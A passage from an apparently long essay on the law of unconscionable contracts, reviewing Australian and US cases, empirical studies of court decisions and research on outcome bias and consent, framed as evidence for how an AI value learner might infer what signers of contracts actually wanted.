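Two later decisions went against the business. In Stubbings v. Jams 2 (2022), a man with no regular income owned two mortgaged houses and wanted to buy a third. A law firm arranged loans of more than A$1 million from its clients to a company he controlled, with his personal guarantee and all three properties as security. Interest was more than A$8,000 a month. His finances made default predictable, and he defaulted after two monthly payments.

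The lenders' agent took care not to inquire, relying instead on certificates in which a lawyer and an accountant said that Stubbings had received independent advice. All five judges who heard the case held that it would be unconscionable to enforce the loans. The certificates were window dressing, and the agent appreciated how dangerous the loans were to a borrower who understood so little. The court did not abandon Kakavas, which had already treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Stubbings makes it harder for a business to rely on not having asked. It also shows why paperwork can be poor evidence of consent, because the certificates existed to protect the lenders and gave them no information about what Stubbings had understood.

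Productivity Partners v. ACCC (2024) concerned a college whose students paid for online vocational courses with government loans. Until 2015, the college phoned new students some time after they enrolled to check that they wanted the course. It also withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the debt. It stopped doing both although it knew that some recruiters behaved badly, and many people were left owing money for courses they never took part in. The High Court unanimously upheld a finding that this system was unconscionable. It held that judges must consider every applicable factor on the statutory list, and the regulator did not have to prove a special disadvantage for each student.

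The two safeguards were useful because they did not rely on the enrollment form. The call let students answer again without the recruiter in the room, and the other check was based on what they did afterwards. If a student enrolls and never logs in, that is fairly good evidence that she didn't want the course, or no longer does. Once the college dropped these checks, it could treat her silence as agreement. Kobelt's customers, by contrast, kept using what they had agreed to, which is one reason to take their approval more seriously.

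### Capacity and conduct compared with process and terms

The judge-made Australian principle and the usual American test differ at several points.

| | Usual American test | Amadio principle |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the choice | Surprise or oppression, which a take-it-or-leave-it form may supply | A special disadvantage that seriously impairs judgment of one's own interests |
| Other side's knowledge | Relevant, but not usually required | Required, though deliberate ignorance is enough |
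| Terms | Must be unfairly one-sided | Need not be one-sided, but fairness can be a defense |

The differences between the American and Australian tests matter most when the terms are ordinary but the customer's judgment is impaired. If a casino lets an obviously drunk man play baccarat all night at standard odds, an American judge would struggle to find a one-sided term to strike out, because the harm comes from the number of bets. The Australian principle could protect the gambler, because the High Court mentioned intoxication as something that could make him a victim.

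Unconscionability can also protect someone who understood the bargain. In Thorne v. Kennedy (2017), a woman had moved to Australia to marry a wealthy man. Shortly before the wedding, he told her he would call it off unless she signed an agreement that would leave her very little if they separated. Her own lawyer explained the agreement and strongly advised her not to sign. She signed anyway, and the High Court set it aside. Her fiancé had put her in a position where refusing would mean losing the marriage, her home and probably her right to stay in the country.

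The principle is less useful against standard forms. Uber could not have known David Heller's income when he accepted its arbitration clause, so the Australian judges would probably have found no predatory state of mind. Since 2010 Australia has dealt with many such clauses through separate legislation on unfair terms in standard consumer contracts. Under that legislation, a term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance, goes further than the business reasonably needs and would cause the customer detriment. The customer doesn't have to show special disadvantage. An Australian court can therefore strike out an unfair term without finding that the customer was unable to choose. This is harder under the American test, which combines the two questions.

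The knowledge requirement is no more useful for learning what people want here than it would have been in Heller's case. If Kakavas had hidden a complete loss of self-control from Crown, he would still have lost the case, even though his bets would have been almost no evidence of his interests. The findings about his periods away from the tables and his bargaining over limits are more informative, because they concern what he could do when he chose to.

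## Discover Bank (2005) and AT&T v. Concepcion (2011), where a term was condemned for the public's sake

Most of the people in the earlier cases stood to lose something large, such as their furniture, their savings or months of wages. Christopher Boehr complained about a $29 late fee, and Vincent and Liza Concepcion about a $30.22 tax charge. They wanted to sue on behalf of everyone the company had treated the same way, but their contracts forbade it. Courts applying California law called that ban unconscionable, although they worried mainly about what companies could do to the public if it were valid.

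### A late fee and a notice in the mail

Boehr had held a Discover credit card since 1986. In July 1999 the bank sent its cardholders a notice adding an arbitration clause to their agreements. The clause let either side insist on arbitration and barred both from combining their claims with other people's or bringing a class action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same complaint. A cardholder who objected had to tell the bank and stop using the card. Boehr did neither, and the bank treated this as acceptance.

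He sued two years later. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), he claimed that the bank charged the late fee on payments that arrived on the due date but after 1:00 p.m., a deadline it had not disclosed. Hardly anyone will go through a legal proceeding to recover $29, and no lawyer will take the case for a share of it. A class action combines enough of these claims to be worth a lawyer's time. Without one, a company that takes a few dollars from each of a million customers can expect to keep nearly all of the money.

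The court did not hold that every class-action waiver is unconscionable. It set three conditions:

- The waiver is in a consumer contract of adhesion.
- Disputes under the contract will predictably involve small sums.
- The customer alleges that the company deliberately schemed to cheat large numbers of people out of a little money each.

The justices reasoned that when all three are present, the waiver in practice exempts the company from responsibility for its own fraud. Under a California statute, contracts with that aim are "against the policy of the law".

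The justices fitted this reasoning into the usual two-part test. They found a procedural defect in a notice that bound any cardholder who did not close the account. They found the waiver substantively one-sided because credit card companies do not bring class actions against their customers, so only the customers gave anything up. They also rejected a partial dissenter's view that small claims courts, government prosecutions and informal settlements were adequate substitutes.

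Little of this depended on how Boehr himself had fared. In Szetela v. Discover Bank (2002), an earlier decision the justices relied on, another cardholder had arbitrated individually and recovered the $29 he wanted. California's Court of Appeal still held his waiver unconscionable, because few other customers would go to that trouble. In the same passage, it said the waiver violated public policy by giving the bank a "get out of jail free" card.

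The third condition is also hard to reconcile with the rule that judges must assess a contract as of the day the parties made it. A company may adopt a scheme to cheat its customers years after that day, and under the California rule the customer only had to allege such a scheme. The condition makes sense as a way to deter fraud, but it is very little help to a judge deciding whether Boehr got a bad bargain in 1999.

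### Two free phones and a $7,500 promise

The Concepcions signed up for cell phone service in February 2002 and received two phones advertised as free. The company, which later became AT&T Mobility, charged them 7.75 percent sales tax on the phones' full retail value of about $390. They sued in March 2006, claiming the advertisement was fraudulent, and the trial court joined their case to a proposed class action.

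The federal appeals court's decision, *Laster v. AT&T Mobility LLC* (Bea, 2009), explains that AT&T rewrote its arbitration clause nine months after the Concepcions sued. The new clause still banned class actions but was unusually generous to a customer who complained alone. If an arbitrator awarded a California customer more than AT&T's last written offer before the arbitrator was chosen, AT&T would pay $7,500 and twice the customer's legal fees. AT&T would also cover the cost of the arbitration unless the claim was frivolous or made for an improper purpose. The hearing would be in the customer's own county, or by telephone if the claim was small and the customer preferred it. Either side could go to small claims court instead.

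The promise gave AT&T a strong reason to settle small claims in full. If it refused to pay a $30.22 claim and lost, it would owe more than $7,500. So paying at once was cheaper if the customer had more than about a 0.4 percent chance of winning, even before counting legal fees and the cost of the hearing.

The trial judge, Dana Sabraw, thought the Concepcions would do better under this arrangement than in a class action, which might take years and end in a chance to claim a small percentage of a few dollars. But he had to apply the rule from Boehr's case, so he held the waiver unconscionable. The appeals court agreed. Bea accepted in a footnote that the clause essentially guaranteed full payment to any wronged customer who filed a claim, and called this a good thing. The problem was that "not every aggrieved customer will file a claim". Since AT&T would pay early to avoid the $7,500, a customer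 could expect to gain only $30.22, and most people would not think that worth the time.

Both judges could be right. Suppose a phone company wrongly charges a million customers $30 each, and 1,000 of them are willing to complain. If the contract allowed a class action, every customer would end up with a $10 credit on their bill.

| | Individual claims only | Class action |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer who complains | $30 | $10 |
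| Each customer who does nothing | $0 | $10 |
| Total the company repays | $30,000 | $10 million |
| What it keeps of the $30 million | $29.97 million | $20 million |

A woman who always disputes wrong charges could read the waiver, understand it and sensibly prefer it. Customers who never complain would lose $10 if the credit were automatic. If they had to fill in a form to get it, many would receive nothing with or without the waiver. A $10 loss would be a strange reason to call a contract shocking. But a company that can keep $29.97 million has much less reason to stop overcharging people, including future customers.

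A single customer who refused the waiver would raise the company's potential liability by only a few dollars, which wouldn't change its behavior. She therefore has little reason to hold out for the right to join a class action, particularly if the phone costs slightly less without it. But if a million customers each reason this way, correctly, the company risks little by cheating them. This can happen even if every customer understood the clause, weighed it sensibly and could have chosen another phone company. So the label "unconscionable" does not show that a particular signer made a flawed choice, and a value learner that assumed it did would wrongly treat a customer's preference for the waiver as a mistake.

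The Concepcions' signatures are not good evidence that they approved of the clause either, because they signed a form they could not negotiate, almost five years before AT&T offered the $7,500. Their repeated renewals are weak evidence too, since most people renew a phone contract because of the phone.

### Why the Supreme Court displaced the rule

AT&T also argued that federal law prevented California from applying its rule. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that "exist at law or in equity for the revocation of any contract". This exception, known as the savings clause, lets a court reject an arbitration agreement for fraud, duress or unconscionability, because those defenses apply to contracts in general. The California Supreme Court had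 thought the exception covered its rule too, because the rule applied to any class-action waiver in a consumer contract, whether or not the contract mentioned arbitration.

The US Supreme Court disagreed in April 2011 by five votes to four. It held that the California rule was an obstacle to the purposes of the federal act, according to SCOTUSblog's *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*. Justice Scalia wrote that one of those purposes was to allow quick, simple procedures suited to the dispute. He said that requiring class arbitration "interferes with fundamental attributes of arbitration", in a passage quoted by Wiley Rein, a law firm that filed a brief in the case. In his view, a state could not require class procedures in every consumer arbitration, either by statute or by calling their absence unconscionable.

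Justice Thomas supplied the fifth vote but read the act as preserving only defenses that concern how the parties made the agreement, such as fraud or duress. In Arthur Leff's terms, a court could then refuse to enforce an arbitration clause for procedural unconscionability but not for substantive unconscionability. No other justice adopted this reading, which would have left little of the unconscionability doctrine for arbitration clauses.

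Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, objected that Scalia had made the wrong comparison. A class arbitration is slower than one person's arbitration over $30.22, but the fair comparison is with a class action in court. This is a good objection, because much of the apparent efficiency of individual arbitration comes from claims that nobody brings.

The Supreme Court ruled on the power of states, not on whether AT&T's waiver was fair. The same clause went from unconscionable in 2009 to enforceable in 2011 without anyone learning anything new about what customers wanted. People could still challenge arbitration agreements as unconscionable, as the later California decisions in favor of Ken Kho and Evangelina Yanez Fuentes show. But the ruling protected the waivers themselves, and many scholars predicted that consumer class actions would largely disappear.

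### Nursing homes in West Virginia

Far more was at stake in Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown (2012), in which the Supreme Court considered together three lawsuits by people who blamed nursing homes for a relative's death. Clarence Brown, who had severe cerebral palsy, had lived in the Marmet home for eight years when it added an arbitration clause to his admission agreement. Leo Taylor's wife signed the same clause for him. In the third case, a daughter signed a 73-page agreement with another home for her 94-year-old mother, who had Alzheimer's disease.

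West Virginia's highest court had refused to send any of them to arbitration. For all three, it held that public policy forbids a nursing home to require arbitration of a negligence claim before the negligence has happened. In the alternative, it held that the clauses signed for Brown and Taylor were unconscionable.

In a unanimous, unsigned opinion, the Supreme Court rejected the public policy reason because it was a blanket rule against arbitrating one type of claim. The justices were concerned that this invalid rule had influenced the finding of unconscionability, so they told the state court to consider whether the two clauses would still be unenforceable "absent that general public policy", under principles not specific to arbitration. The state court replied that unconscionability was a separate defense and left the trial courts to apply it to the facts.

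In *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (2025), Zipursky and Takhshid use these two cases to argue that traditional unconscionability concerns an injustice between the two parties in court, so severe that a judge will not help enforce it. A family that signs whatever a nursing home puts in front of it, on behalf of a helpless relative, may well have such a claim. The Concepcions did not, because their bargain with AT&T was arguably a good one. The California justices had decided that companies should not be able to use standard forms to escape consumer law. That may be a sound policy, but it is a different reason for refusing to enforce a contract.

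*Marmet* supports this reading less firmly than Zipursky and Takhshid suggest. The justices asked for principles "not specific to arbitration", so they may have been separating general rules from rules aimed at arbitration, rather than injustice to one person from the public interest. They separated general rules from arbitration rules again in 2017, in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark*. But the distinction between private injustice and public policy does not depend on what the justices meant, because it is clear enough from the California court's reasons in Boehr's case.

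### Public policy as a separate defense

Courts have long refused to enforce some contracts for reasons unrelated to how either party fared. A judge will not enforce a promise to sell a kidney, even if the seller understood the operation and the buyer paid generously. In most places, a car manufacturer cannot require buyers to give up the right to sue if a defect injures them. Zipursky and Takhshid point out that a driver with excellent medical insurance might gladly accept that condition for a much lower price. The law overrides her choice, in order to protect the product liability system, and a judge need not claim that she made a mistake.

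Their main example is Tunkl v. Regents (1963), in which a California hospital had made a patient sign away his right to sue for negligence. The state supreme court held the release void. It listed six features of contracts that affect the public interest, such as a business suitable for regulation, a service of practical necessity, and a customer who comes under the business's control. Some of the other features, such as a stronger party and a standard form, resemble a test for unconscionability. But the court was asking whether hospitals should be able to contract out of their duty of care, so the release would have been void even if the patient had been a doctor who had read every word.

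Treating a public policy question as one of unconscionability can also lose a case. In Jordan v. Diamond Equipment, an Arkansas landscaper rented a small loader and suffered a severe spinal injury when it flipped over on a slope. He said the company had not warned him to use it only on nearly flat ground. The court upheld a release in the rental papers, observing that the parties' bargaining power was not grossly unequal and that he had signed. Justice Imber, dissenting, objected that the majority had ignored the public policy question of whether companies that rent out dangerous machines should be free of liability for the injuries they cause. The landscaper had probably paid a fair price for a short rental, so he had little hope of showing that the bargain was shocking. He had a better argument that the release was bad for public safety.

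### The case for a broad doctrine

Defenders of a broader doctrine can cite its history. The official comment to section 2-302 explains that courts had previously dealt with unfair clauses indirectly, for instance by straining the meaning of words or finding a clause contrary to public policy. The drafters wanted judges to rule on unfairness openly. In Sanchez v. Valencia Holding (2015), the California justices included terms that "contravene the public interest or public policy" in their description of unconscionability. But "public policy" is vague, and critics can reply that judges who rely on it are making choices that belong to the legislature. Zipursky and Takhshid answer that the phrase covers well-established rules, many of which judges created before any legislature acted.

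A stronger reply is that the harm to the public is largely the sum of small harms to the people who signed. A phone company applies one standard arbitration clause to millions of people, almost none of whom read it. When they sign, nobody knows which of them the company will overcharge or which of those will complain. A judge who assesses the clause as of that day has to consider its effect on customers in general, because that is also the best estimate of its effect on any one of them. In the example of the million customers, someone with the average chance of complaining would expect to recover three cents from an overcharge under the waiver and $10 without it.

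This narrows the gap between the two kinds of reason but does not close it. The average is misleading for a customer who knows she will complain. It also leaves out the benefit of a class action to people who never dealt with the company, such as customers of a competitor that behaves better because it saw the company pay.

The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" of the law influence judges, took the broad approach in its Restatement of Consumer Contracts. An adviser to the project described it as a "grand bargain". Businesses may bind customers to terms that few will read, provided they give notice and a chance to review them, and courts police the terms mainly through unconscionability and the law of deception. The April 2022 draft, a version of which the Institute approved, makes a term substantively unconscionable if its effect is to do any of the following:

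- unreasonably limit the business's liability, or the consumer's remedies, for death, personal injury, or a loss that the business caused intentionally or negligently
- unreasonably expand the consumer's liability, or the business's remedies or powers of enforcement, when the consumer breaks the contract
- unreasonably limit the consumer's ability to complain or to seek reasonable redress for a violation of a legal right

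Zipursky and Takhshid fear that this will backfire because judges who see the word "unconscionable" will look for something shocking in the case before them, and will enforce clauses that an older court would have struck down on policy grounds. Under a comment in the draft, public policy remains a separate defense, but they think the comment is too narrow to help because its heading and examples concern contracts that conflict with statutes or other public law.

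Their fear seems reasonable given what happened to the landscaper, but the draft's list reduces the danger. If a homeowner rented the same loader, a judge following the draft would ask whether the release unreasonably limited the company's liability for injury, and would not need to find the rental shocking. The list would help less with the waiver in Boehr's agreement, even though the item on redress describes that waiver well, because a Restatement cannot override a federal statute. A court that used the draft to require class arbitration would face the same objection that defeated the Concepcions.

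## What the cases share, where they differ, and how courts decide across many cases

The table compares thirteen of the cases. "Strong" means direct evidence of a defect, such as an illegible page or believable testimony. "Some" means the evidence was disputed, indirect or about customers in general.

| Case | Misunderstanding | Faulty reasoning | Lack of options | Terms | Did the court refuse enforcement? | Whose interest the ruling protected |
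|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams (1965) | Strong | Little | Some | Harsh | Undecided; sent back | The buyer's |
| Jones (1969) | Some | Little | Some | Extreme | Yes | The buyers' |
| Amadio (1983) | Strong | Little | Little | Extreme | Yes | The guarantors' |
| Discover Bank (2005) | Little | Little | Little | Harsh for small claims | Yes, under California law | The public's |
| Concepcion (2011) | Little | Little | Little | Arguably fair | Lower courts yes, Supreme Court no | The company's |
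| Kakavas (2013) | Some | Some | None | Ordinary or better | No | The casino's |
| B&B Investment (2014) | Strong | Some | Some | Extreme | Yes | Borrowers' as a group |
| James (2016) | Strong | Some | Some | Extreme | Yes | The borrower's |
| Thorne v. Kennedy (2017) | None | Little | Strong | Extreme | Yes | The wife's |
| Kho (2019) | Strong | Little | Some | Modestly unfair | Yes | The employee's |
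| Kobelt (2019) | Some | Little | Strong | Disputed | No | The storekeeper's, and customers' freedom to use book-up |
| Heller (2020) | Strong | Little | Some | Extreme | Yes | Drivers' |
| Fuentes (2026) | Strong | Little | Some | Possibly fair | Undecided; sent back | The employee's, so far |

### Patterns among the thirteen cases

Misunderstanding is the best-documented defect. Seven cases had strong evidence of it, and none ended with a ruling that held the person to the terms, although Williams and Fuentes ended without a decision on the point. It is also the easiest defect to prove, because a judge can look at the contract or ask what the salesman said.

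No court in the table granted relief just because someone had weighed known terms badly. The borrowers in New Mexico and Delaware may have reasoned poorly, but they had also misunderstood their loans. Kakavas's case comes closest to one of faulty reasoning alone, and he lost.

The wife in Thorne v. Kennedy and Kobelt's customers broadly understood what they were agreeing to and had few alternatives, but the two cases had opposite results. The wife won because her fiancé had created the pressure with an ultimatum before the wedding, whereas Kobelt had not made his customers poor or remote. Asking who created the pressure is a reasonable way to decide who behaved badly, but it doesn't show that she chose any worse than they did.

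Courts gave relief in all six cases with extreme terms. The employee in Kho won even though his terms were only modestly unfair, because the process was so bad. Discover Bank is the other exception, because the court condemned the class-action waiver with little evidence that the cardholder had chosen badly.

The last column also separates rulings about one person from rulings about a group. Russell calls the first approach "tailored" and uses the New Mexico and Delaware loans to show the difference. The New Mexico court asked whether rates above 1,000 percent were too high for anyone, while the Delaware judge examined what Gloria James had believed and how she had borrowed before. A tailored test would probably deny relief to a borrower who read the schedule and repaid in two weeks. Only a tailored ruling is much help in finding out whether a particular person chose badly. Russell prefers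 tailoring because a loan that is a mistake for one customer may be what another prefers. He concedes that it makes class actions harder, and suggests grouping similar borrowers, such as those the lender should have expected to keep renewing.

These patterns could easily be accidental. The cases are famous or unusual, and each illustrates a different mix of process and terms, so we can't tell from them how often courts rule in any particular way.

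### DiMatteo and Rich's 148 decisions

DiMatteo and Rich coded a larger set of cases to study how courts decide. They searched the Westlaw legal database for decisions that mentioned both unconscionability and section 2-302, and found 101 from 1968 to 1980 and 86 from 1991 to 2003. They kept 148 after dropping 27 that mentioned the doctrine only in passing, six lower-court rulings in cases that also had an appeal decision, and six that an appeal court had sent back without useful guidance.

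Two people independently read each opinion and recorded seventeen features, such as whether the contract was a standard form, whether the price was excessive and whether the judge found each kind of unconscionability. They agreed 93.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested fifteen hypotheses, twelve on all the cases together and three on changes between the two periods.

Claims succeeded in 56 of the 148 cases, or 38 percent. The rate rose from 34 percent in the earlier period to 41 percent in the later one, a difference small enough to be chance. Over the same periods, the share of cases about contracts other than sales of goods grew from 54 to 85 percent. Judges rewrote the contract in only four of the 56 successful cases, as Wachtler did with the freezer sale in Jones.

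Simple success rates can mislead because the features tend to occur together. For example, consumers sign more standard forms than merchants do. DiMatteo and Rich therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of success when the others stay the same.

| Feature | Claims that succeeded when it was present | Odds multiplied by | Significant at the 5 percent level? |
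|---|---|---|---|
| Grossly one-sided terms | Not reported | 93.7 | Yes |
| Consumer, not merchant | 48 of 98 (merchants: 8 of 50) | 5.4 | Yes |
| Unsophisticated, uneducated or poor party | 22 of 26 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Excessive price | 17 of 22 | 5.0 | No, but close |
| Clause limiting one side's liability | Not reported | 3.5 | No, but close |
| Standard form | 45 of 105 | 2.7 | No |
| Negotiated or conspicuous clause | 8 of 36 | 1.3 | No |
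| Lawyer involved before signing | 0 of 8 | Not in the regression | |

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A claim that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of winning has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 93.7 raises the chance to about 83 percent. DiMatteo and Rich make the common mistake of saying that winning is 93.74 times more likely. In this example it is about seventeen times more likely, which is still a very large difference.

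However, one-sidedness may not have caused the results. The researchers judged it from the court opinions, and a judge who has decided to strike down a contract will naturally describe it as one-sided. A better test would be to show the contracts to people who did not know the results and ask them how harsh the terms were.

DiMatteo and Rich concluded that no procedural factor was significant, but the signer's lack of sophistication was, and their own review of the case law lists education and experience among the procedural factors. Their conclusion holds for standard forms and conspicuous clauses. They predicted that a claim would be less likely to succeed if the clause was negotiated or conspicuous, and the raw figures supported this. The regression showed no significant effect, and the slight effect it did show was in the opposite direction.

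This result does not fit well with the theory they draw from the study, that courts are looking for a truer form of consent than a signature. The simple counts fit it better, especially since all eight people who had lawyers lost. The regression and the counts may differ because negotiation and legal advice improve the terms. A customer whose lawyer removes the worst clause has less to complain about later, and in the regression the outcome is then attributed to the fairer terms rather than to the lawyer. The study cannot show whether that happened.

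DiMatteo and Rich also accept that consent does not explain everything. They point out that courts refuse to enforce a penalty clause even if two equally sophisticated parties negotiated every word.

### How often bad terms are enough

The same study gives some idea of how courts use the two parts of the test together. DiMatteo and Rich report the totals separately, but the numbers can be combined.

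| What the judge found | Cases | Held unconscionable |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 41 | 40 |
| Substantive only | 18 | 15 |
| Procedural only | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 87 | 0 |

They say that all fifteen claims with only a substantive finding succeeded, but their totals imply that there were eighteen such claims and that three failed. Even so, courts usually granted relief when they found bad terms but not bad process, although the textbook rule requires both. Only one person won on a finding of bad process alone.

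McCall (2020), in *Demystifying Unconscionability*, reached a similar view from 463 federal and state decisions reported between 2013 and 2017. He calls it a myth that a party must prove both procedural and substantive unconscionability, and argues that courts apply the doctrine more simply and predictably than the two-part test suggests. *Sliding Scales of Justice* similarly observes that courts have tended to treat procedural unconscionability as a limit on the doctrine rather than the reason for it.

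Judges may not assess process and terms independently. In DiMatteo and Rich's sample of 148 cases, judges found bad process in 43 and bad terms in 59. If the two findings were unrelated, we would expect both in about 17 cases, but judges made both in 41. They found bad process in about 70 percent of the cases where they found bad terms, but in only 2 of the other 89.

There are innocent explanations for this. Companies have more reason to hide a bad term than a good one, so the two defects really do occur together. A judge who thinks the terms are fair can also reject the claim without considering the process, as the Court of Appeal did in Fuentes's case, and a coder would find no procedural defect to record. But a judge appalled by the terms may also look harder for a defect in the signing, or treat the terms as evidence of one, as Wright did in Williams. The numbers are consistent with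 all of these explanations. An experiment could help separate them by giving judges identical accounts of a signing, with fair terms for some and harsh terms for others, and asking them to rate only the process.

Two of the cases that Russell describes show how much the quality of the inquiry varies. In Quicken Loans v. Brown (2012), the West Virginia court studied the lender's training materials and the loan agent's notes, which recorded her efforts to save the deal when the borrower was worried. This gave the court evidence about the process that was independent of the interest rate. In Citibank v. DeCristoforo (2011), a Massachusetts trial judge cut a credit card's penalty rate from 55 percent to 18 percent, after repeatedly criticizing the card industry on the basis of a television documentary. The appeal court overturned his decision because the parties had not properly argued unconscionability.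 The record also lacked the full contract.

### Arbitration clauses and other terms

The type of clause matters too. In *Judicial Attitudes Toward Arbitration and the Resurgence of Unconscionability*, Randall (2004) compared decisions from 1982–83 with those from 2002–03. She counted only cases in which a court ruled on unconscionability, and left out family agreements and plea bargains. If a court deleted an unfair provision and enforced the rest of an arbitration agreement, she counted that as a finding of unconscionability.

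| Years | Arbitration agreements held unconscionable | Other contracts held unconscionable |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | 1 of 8 (12.5 percent) | 8 of 46 (17.4 percent) |
| 2002–03 | 81 of 161 (50.3 percent) | 19 of 74 (25.6 percent) |

Randall gives the earlier rate for other contracts as 15.2 percent, but her totals imply 17.4 percent. This discrepancy is unimportant because the early arbitration figure rests on a single successful claim, and one more would have doubled it. The later gap between arbitration and other contracts is much more reliable.

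She attributes it largely to judges' hostility to arbitration. Her best evidence is that courts struck down rules about confidentiality or the place of a hearing in arbitration agreements, but routinely enforced similar rules elsewhere. *The Unconscionability Game* offers a related explanation, that the doctrine's flexibility gave skeptical courts a way to resist the US Supreme Court's support for arbitration. Broome (2006), in *An Unconscionable Application of the Unconscionability Doctrine*, found the same pattern in California. According to Russell's summary of his figures, the state's appeal courts struck down nearly half of the arbitration provisions they considered, but just over one in ten other terms.

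But a higher failure rate doesn't prove hostility, since the clauses may have been worse. Randall herself mentions that companies had begun to draft arbitration agreements more aggressively. Landrum (2014), in *Much Ado About Nothing?*, found wide variation between states and concluded that the decisions often do not support the assumption that state courts are hostile to arbitration. Either way, the signers' understanding is unlikely to account for the gap, because people ignore fine print about warranties and late fees just as they ignore it about arbitration.

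Arbitration also accounts for much of the growth in the case law. Charles Knapp, a law professor whose figures Russell cites, counted 16 unconscionability decisions in 1990 and 155 in 2008. Of the 2008 decisions, 115 concerned arbitration clauses. Many scholars inferred that courts had stopped using the doctrine against bad prices and other central terms.

Russell disagrees, but he deliberately gives no success rate. He describes nine recent disputes over loans, bank fees and land. In one, a man had signed away a New York lot worth more than $1 million for $5,000, apparently believing that his claim to it was weak. The courts finally held the contract unconscionable, or refused to enforce it, in only four of the nine. Most of the other rulings let a claim continue. These disputes show that judges still consider whether a price is unconscionable, which was Russell's main point, but nine selected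 disputes can't be used to estimate how often customers win.

### Judging a bargain after it has gone wrong

Judges nearly always hear about a bargain after it has gone badly for the person complaining. The law requires them to assess it as of the day of signing, but experiments suggest that this is difficult. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one scenario, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. In some versions the operation succeeds, and in others the patient dies.

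The students rated the decision as worse when the patient died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Yet the students who were asked generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings. Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which makes people overestimate how predictable an event was. The students had the 8 percent figure in front of them when they rated the decision.

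In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment online with nearly 700 people and found a larger effect than the original.

Judges are sometimes right to learn from an outcome. If a judge does not know how risky a loan was, the borrower's default is some evidence that it was very risky. In the surgery scenario, the risk is stated, so there is no need to infer it from the outcome. The risk is rarely stated in real cases, so it is hard to say when a judge has relied too much on the outcome. The bets in Kakavas are unusual because anyone can calculate the odds. Kakavas was still winning nine months after his return, and it is difficult to imagine him suing the casino then. The odds were no worse on the later bets that he asked the court to undo.

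The danger of hindsight is greatest for clauses that do nothing until a customer defaults, like the one in Williams. A judge who hears the case after the seizure may give too little weight to the chance that the customer would have kept paying.

Experience on the bench does not remove the problem, though the evidence is mixed. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges and told them how the appeal had supposedly ended. Asked which result had been most likely beforehand, the judges tended to pick the one they had just been told. But in the researchers' later experiments on police searches, judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the search had turned up evidence. Judges have detailed precedent to follow on searches, which may have helped. Although none of these experiments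 tested contracts, the first result is probably the better comparison for unconscionability, where judges have much less guidance.

### What ordinary people count as consent

Judges often treat misunderstanding as a reason to doubt that someone consented, but most people seem to use the word "consent" differently. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar and psychologist Roseanna Sommers gave people more than two dozen scenarios, including surgery, police searches and contracts, in which one person agrees to something because another lied. Most respondents said that the deceived person had still consented.

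*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) reports four studies in which a seller lies to a customer about the deal, the written contract contradicts the lie, and the customer signs without reading it. People without legal training, unlike those with it, tended to think that the customer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written. The fine print also made lay respondents less willing to sue, complain or warn others.

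People who say that a deceived customer consented may mean only that she is responsible for having signed, so the studies do not show that Judge Wright was wrong to doubt Williams's consent. Although they are good evidence of whom people blame, they are a poor guide to what the signer would have chosen.

### The bargains that never reach a judge

A customer who thinks her signature binds her will not look for a lawyer, however badly the seller misled her. The decided cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample of the contracts people sign.

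Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans. Of the 2,000 borrowers who misunderstand the terms, 30 percent, or 600, default. Of the 8,000 who understand them, 5 percent, or 400, default. People who misunderstood are therefore a fifth of the borrowers but three-fifths of the defaulters. If one defaulter in a hundred goes to court, a judge will see six who misunderstood and four who did not. If those who misunderstood are half as likely to sue, because they blame themselves, the judge will see three of them and four of the others. In either case, nobody could use the litigants to estimate the share of all borrowers who misunderstood without also knowing how often each group defaults and sues.

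Settlement also distorts the sample. If a sympathetic borrower has a recording of the salesman's lies, the lender will usually pay her to drop the case, and a lawyer will turn away a borrower with no evidence. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes courts end up deciding tend to be the close ones. In their simplest model, where both sides have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win about half of the decided cases whether the law is strict or generous, because the parties adjust their settlements to the law.

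For this reason, the 38 percent success rate that DiMatteo and Rich found is not good evidence for their claim that unconscionability is hard to prove. If courts became more generous, companies might settle more of the strong claims and customers might bring more of the weak ones, so the rate could stay the same. Real disputes depart from the model, partly because a bank that uses the same form for a million customers has far more to lose from a precedent than any one customer has to gain. Such a bank may settle every case it expects to lose.

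The decisions also leave out satisfied signers, who have no reason to sue, so no judge records what they wanted. To judge whether illegible print is a good sign of a flawed choice, a researcher would need to know how many people signed an illegible page but would gladly have accepted its terms if they had been able to read them.

Most contract disputes that reach a court leave no published opinion. In *Contract Law and Civil Justice in Local Courts*, Hwang and Weinstein-Tull (2026) estimate that local courts hear more than 80 percent of contract cases. These courts handle disputes over small sums, such as unpaid debts and home repair bills, and in many states their judges don't need law degrees. Many debt cases end by default because the customer never responds.

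The two researchers interviewed local judges in Arizona and Pennsylvania and found that the judges knew relatively little about the doctrine of unconscionability. They relied on their sense of fairness, the wording of the contract and persuading the parties to settle. A customer like Williams who is sued for a few hundred dollars today will probably appear before such a judge, who may care a good deal about whether the deal was fair without considering the process and the terms separately.

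## Whether a value learner could use the two-part test

A court can decide whether to enforce a contract without settling what the signer really wanted, but a value learner has to work out what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot settle this. The result applies to signing a loan as much as to anything else people do.

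### One signed loan and its explanations
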